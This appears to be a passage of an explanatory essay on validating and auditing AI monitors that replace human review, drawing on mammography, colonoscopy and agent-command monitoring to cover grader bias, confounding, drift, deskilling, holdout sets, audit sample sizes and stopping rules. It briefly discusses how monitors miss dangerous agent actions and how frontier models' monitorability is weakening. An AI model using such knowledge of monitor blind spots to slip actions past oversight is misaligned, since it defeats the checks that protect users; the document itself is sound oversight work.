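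Using a model as the grader could add another bias. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) shows that a model's grading errors only rescale the difference between two groups if the model is equally accurate in both, but can reverse the difference if it is not. The grader here may well be less accurate on monitored sessions, since harmful actions that got past one language model may also look harmless to another. In an extreme case, the true rate of harm could be 7% in both groups, but the grader could recognise 90% of the harm in manual sessions and only 34% in monitored ones. Grading more sessions would not correct this bias. Anthropic could check for it by asking people who don't know which mode each session used to grade a random sample from both groups, including sessions the model had graded harmless.

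The number of sessions is missing too. With 200 in each group, the 95% interval for the difference would just include zero, while with 2,000 it would run from about 2.6 to 5.2 points.

Each of these explanations would need to have a fairly large effect to account for the whole gap, and the result is in the same direction as the controlled study's. It is reasonable evidence that the monitor is not causing more serious harm among typical users, but much weaker evidence about careful users working on production systems.

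Anthropic made the monitor the default on some subscription plans in August and left it optional for enterprise customers, whose work is probably different. Choosing the default at random for each account would have removed the confounding, because Anthropic could then have compared all sessions by assigned default, whichever mode people later picked. Switching would still make the groups more alike, so Anthropic would also need to report how many users switched.

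### How PRAIM handled radiologists' choices

Without random assignment, researchers can try to correct statistically for people's choices. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach in PRAIM, a study of 463,094 women screened at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and each could choose whether to use an AI-supported viewer. The AI tagged examinations it classified as clearly normal and alerted radiologists when they judged an examination normal that it had classified as highly suspicious. An examination belonged to the AI group if at least one radiologist used the viewer.

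Radiologists could see the normal tag in the worklist when they chose their software. In feedback sessions during the study, the researchers learned that some radiologists read the normal-tagged examinations in the AI viewer and then switched to their old software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer at first could not enlarge all four images together. This switching left 46.7% of examinations in the control group without the normal tag, compared with 40.6% in the AI group, and made the original analysis plan unsuitable.

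The researchers replaced it with overlap weighting. For each examination, they estimated the probability e that the radiologists would use the AI, based on who was reading and whether the AI had tagged the examination as normal. An examination in the AI group gets a weight of 1 − e, and one in the control group gets a weight of e. If a pair of radiologists uses the AI for 80 of 100 normal-tagged examinations, e is 0.8, so those 80 count 0.2 each and the other 20 count 0.8 each, giving each group a total weight of 16. Pairs who almost always or almost never used the AI count for little, because they provide hardly any comparison between the groups.

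| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group | Relative difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unweighted | 6.4 | 6.0 | +8% |
| Cancers found, weighted | 6.7 | 5.7 | +17.6% (+5.7% to +30.8%) |
| Recalls, unweighted | 44.5 | 38.4 | +16% |
| Recalls, weighted | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% (−6.5% to +1.7%) |

The non-inferiority margin was a relative 10% on each measure. After weighting, AI-supported reading was non-inferior on recalls and superior on cancer detection. Without weighting, it would have failed the non-inferiority test on recalls, probably because the radiologists who recalled more women also used the AI more.

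Weighting balances only the factors in the model. Eisemann and colleagues checked for remaining bias with a placebo analysis, in which the true effect should be zero, and found a difference of 0.8%. That is reassuring, but the interval ran from −9.9% to +11.6%, so it does not rule out a bias more than half as large as the measured gain in detection. Some evidence from PRAIM depends less on the weighting. Of the 1,679 cancers in the AI group, 204 were found after a radiologist had first read the examination as normal and then accepted the AI's alert, although the other radiologist might have caught some of them anyway. Of the one additional cancer detected per 1,000 women, about 0.6 was in situ, and some in situ cancers might never have caused harm.

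Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, warn that the larger and more precise gains in detection come from non-randomised studies, a pattern one would expect with confounding. Five non-randomised studies, including PRAIM, gave a pooled increase of 22%, compared with 13% in three randomised or paired trials. But the interval for the 13% runs from a 17% decrease to a 55% increase, and the randomised MASAI trial alone found a 29% increase. The pattern is therefore too weak to show that confounding inflated PRAIM's result.

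### Why a result expires

Even an unbiased result describes only one monitor, one kind of work and one period. PRAIM's software was updated ten times during the study and its AI models changed three times, so the result is an average over several versions. Anthropic has also changed the information its monitor can access, and the monitor now checks, for example, whether the destination of a code upload is public or private. Such changes are probably improvements, but earlier error rates no longer describe the current product exactly.

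The systems under review also change. Drawing on the UK AI Security Institute's tests, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make frontier models monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected.

People adapt too. A developer who knows that a monitor checks every command may give the agent vaguer instructions or access to more systems, which would make dangers that were rare during the test more common. Human review can also change before the switch. In June 2026, the share of Claude Code users with a standing rule for shell commands was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks, so a measurement of how well Claude Code users review commands would soon have been out of date.

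Google's screening system, which had met a 5-point margin on older British mammograms, shows how quickly such changes can matter. When Kelly and colleagues ran it in the background at two screening services in late 2023, they set its thresholds from historical data, mostly from 2016. It flagged far more women than they intended:

| | AI recall rate | Human first readers' recall rate |
|---|---|---|
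| Service 1, initial threshold | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| Service 2, initial threshold | 12.3% | 5.3% |
| Service 1, new threshold | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2, new threshold | 10.0% | 4.7% |

More than 99% of the women had no cancer diagnosis within the short follow-up, so the gap in recall rates is almost the same as the gap in specificity. At the initial thresholds, the recall gap was 7 to 7.5 points, which would have failed the 5-point margin. After about two weeks, the researchers raised the thresholds to try to keep the AI within 2 points of the first readers, but only Service 1 reached that target.

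The AI ranked cancers above healthy breasts as well as it had before, so the main fault was in the thresholds. Kelly and colleagues suggest several causes, including newer machines, human readers who had become more selective, and a changing mix of cases. In the older data, the AI had recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer machine and 6.3% of those imaged on its predecessor.

The researchers noticed the problem quickly because recall rates are available immediately. A loss of sensitivity would have been much harder to notice. Fewer than 1% of the women had a confirmed cancer, so even if the AI had missed every cancer, its recall rate would have fallen by less than one percentage point.

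An organisation that has saved its reviewers' decisions doesn't need to repeat the whole human study after every update, as long as the saved cases still resemble current work.

### Losing the control group

Once AI replaces human reviewers, new cases no longer provide the comparison that justified the switch. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that hospitals cannot carry out their usual audits of reporting discrepancies if radiologists no longer read the X-rays.

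In PRAIM, radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers in examinations that the AI had tagged as normal. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if the AI had cleared all such examinations alone, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, with 15% fewer recalls. That may be a good trade-off, but under that policy the programme would have learned of those 20 cancers only when they caused symptoms or appeared at a later screening. It also could not have noticed at the time if the number had risen to 60.

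Schultzberg describes the same problem in software companies that use automated evaluations to decide which product changes to release without a live experiment. The company then measures real outcomes only for the uncertain changes it still tests. The evaluations could stop predicting success for the changes it releases without testing, while the remaining experiments look the same as before. Similarly, if people review only the actions a monitor refers to them, their decisions provide no evidence about the actions it passes.

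The organisation also stops learning what people would have caught, and their skill may fade. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a Polish study of 19 experienced endoscopists, who examine the bowel with a camera. After their centres began using AI in some colonoscopies, they found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 22.4% of the colonoscopies done without it, down from 28.4% before. The comparison covered only three months before and three months after, so a change in patients could explain some of the fall.

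A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. It followed 13 endoscopists before, during and after a period with AI. Among the experienced ones, the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm was 28.3% before and 27.2% afterwards, which was not a significant difference. But the interval includes a fall to about 23%, so the trial does not rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. By the usual formula, detecting a 5-point change from 30% takes about 1,370 colonoscopies per phase in each experience group, twice the 688 that the trial planned.

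The doctors in both studies kept performing colonoscopies, so reviewers who stop reviewing altogether might lose more skill. Nash and colleagues add that radiologists who no longer see normal X-rays could become less sure of what normal looks like, even though they still read the difficult ones.

### Keeping a comparison after the switch

An organisation can preserve much of this information by introducing the monitor gradually. The first step is silent running, also called shadow mode, in which the monitor records a verdict on each case but people make the decisions. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS trial in which radiologists and other clinicians could not see the AI's output. Silent running pairs the monitor's verdicts with human decisions on real work and reveals badly set thresholds before they affect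 anyone. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* notes that such trials vary widely and have no formal guidance, so the organisation should write down in advance how long the trial will last and what the monitor must achieve. Silent running can't show how people will behave once they rely on the monitor.

In a staged rollout, a company with 50 teams could switch ten of them each month, in random order so that the most adventurous teams don't all go first. The teams still waiting serve as a control group. If incidents rise early on, most teams will still have the old process.

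After the rollout, humans can keep reviewing a small random group of cases. In medicine, a group of patients for whom a risk score is withheld is called a holdout set. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes keeping one so that researchers can train later versions of the score on data from patients whose treatment it did not influence. A larger set gives better information but denies more patients the benefit of the score. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) compares the holdout set to the control group in a trial.

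If people catch far fewer dangerous commands than the monitor, leaving some sessions to them is hard to justify. The organisation can reduce the risk by recording the person's decision first, then letting the monitor block the action even if the person approved it. But reviewers who know about the second check may become less careful, so their results could understate how well they would do alone.

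People should also read a random sample of what the monitor passes, as Nash and colleagues recommend for X-rays. For agent actions, a purely random sample would contain very few misses, since the monitor in the first example lets through only about one dangerous action in 10,000. Reading, say, 20% of the passed actions that delete or send data and 0.1% of the rest is more efficient. Each miss is weighted by the inverse of its chance of selection, so one from the first group counts as 5 misses and one from the second counts as 1,000. Including the second group makes the estimate noisy, but it gives reviewers some chance of finding kinds of danger nobody expected.

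Regular seeded cases fill the remaining gap. The organisation can give the same cases to the monitor and the people in the holdout group, and replace some each month so that neither becomes familiar with them.

### How large a monthly audit has to be

Suppose a monitor caught 90% of dangerous commands when it passed its test, and the organisation wants to know if this falls to 85%. If p₀ is the original sensitivity and p₁ the lower one, the number of seeded commands needed is

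n = [z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

where z₁ depends on the acceptable risk of a false alarm and z₂ on the desired chance of detecting the fall. With a 5% risk and an 80% chance, these are 1.645 and 0.84:

n = (1.645 × 0.300 + 0.84 × 0.357)² / 0.05² ≈ 252

If an organisation repeats this test every month, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%, even if the monitor never changes. One correction is to divide the 5% risk among the twelve tests, leaving about 0.42% for each. That raises z₁ to 2.64 and the monthly audit to about 477 commands. An organisation that only needs to detect a 10-point fall can audit about 127.

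Ordinary traffic could not supply this many cases, so the audit uses seeded ones. Breast screening has the same difficulty. The NHS deployment found only 73 cancers in about two months, but Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring performance to within 5 points takes 150 to 200 cancers. The audit's 477 commands also have to be reasonably independent.

This calculation treats the original 90% as exact and assumes that each month's commands are equally difficult. Running the originally tested version of the monitor on the same commands removes the need for both assumptions. If an update makes the monitor miss 6% of commands that it used to catch and catch 1% that it used to miss, about 336 commands are enough at the corrected risk. However, this comparison only detects changes in the monitor. If agents start proposing dangers that are harder to recognise, both versions will do worse and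 the comparison won't reveal the decline.

#### Checking after every case

Some organisations will want to check the results more than once a month. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, note that anyone who keeps checking an ordinary p-value will eventually get a false alarm. They use tests that remain valid however often the evaluator checks.

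A simple version keeps a running score that starts at 1. Each missed command multiplies it by 0.15/0.10, or 1.5, because a miss is that much more likely at 85% sensitivity than at 90%. Each catch multiplies it by 0.85/0.90, or about 0.944. The alarm goes off at 20, which is 1 divided by the 5% risk of a false alarm. If the monitor's sensitivity is still at least 90%, the chance of the score ever reaching 20 is at most 5%. After 100 commands, 15 misses give a score of about 3.4 and 20 misses give about 34.

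If sensitivity is 85% from the start, the alarm takes about 250 commands on average. But a long period of good performance pushes the score close to zero, so the test reacts slowly to a later fall. After 1,000 commands at 90%, the score would typically need about 900 more to return to 1. Restarting the score each year avoids most of this delay, but each restart adds a new 5% risk of a false alarm. Zhou and colleagues also develop versions that detect a change partway through.

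### Stopping rules

An audit is useful only if a bad result leads to action. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends setting warning and stop thresholds in advance and keeping a plan for returning to an earlier version. A result that crosses a threshold should lead to an investigation, suspension or supervised update. For example, an organisation might investigate when the running score reaches 5 and suspend the monitor when it reaches 20. It should also suspend the monitor after certain single events, such as an irreversible deletion of customer data, without waiting for statistical evidence. If the organisation sets these limits only after a bad month, the people who benefit from the monitor can argue that the month was unusual.

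Many organisations don't monitor closely enough to apply such rules. According to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, only 58.1% of hospitals in a national US sample monitored their AI systems after introducing them in 2024, and most of those had no continuous check for drift.

The rule also has to state what replaces a suspended monitor. Returning to human approval may be less safe than keeping the weakened monitor, because a monitor that has fallen from 90% to 85% still catches far more than Anthropic's testers did, and reviewers who have not done the work for a year may do worse than before. If an update caused the fault, going back to the last version that passed is usually better than human approval. If the cause is a new kind of danger, the older version probably misses it too, so the organisation could block the affected actions or send them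 to specialists until a corrected monitor passes the test.
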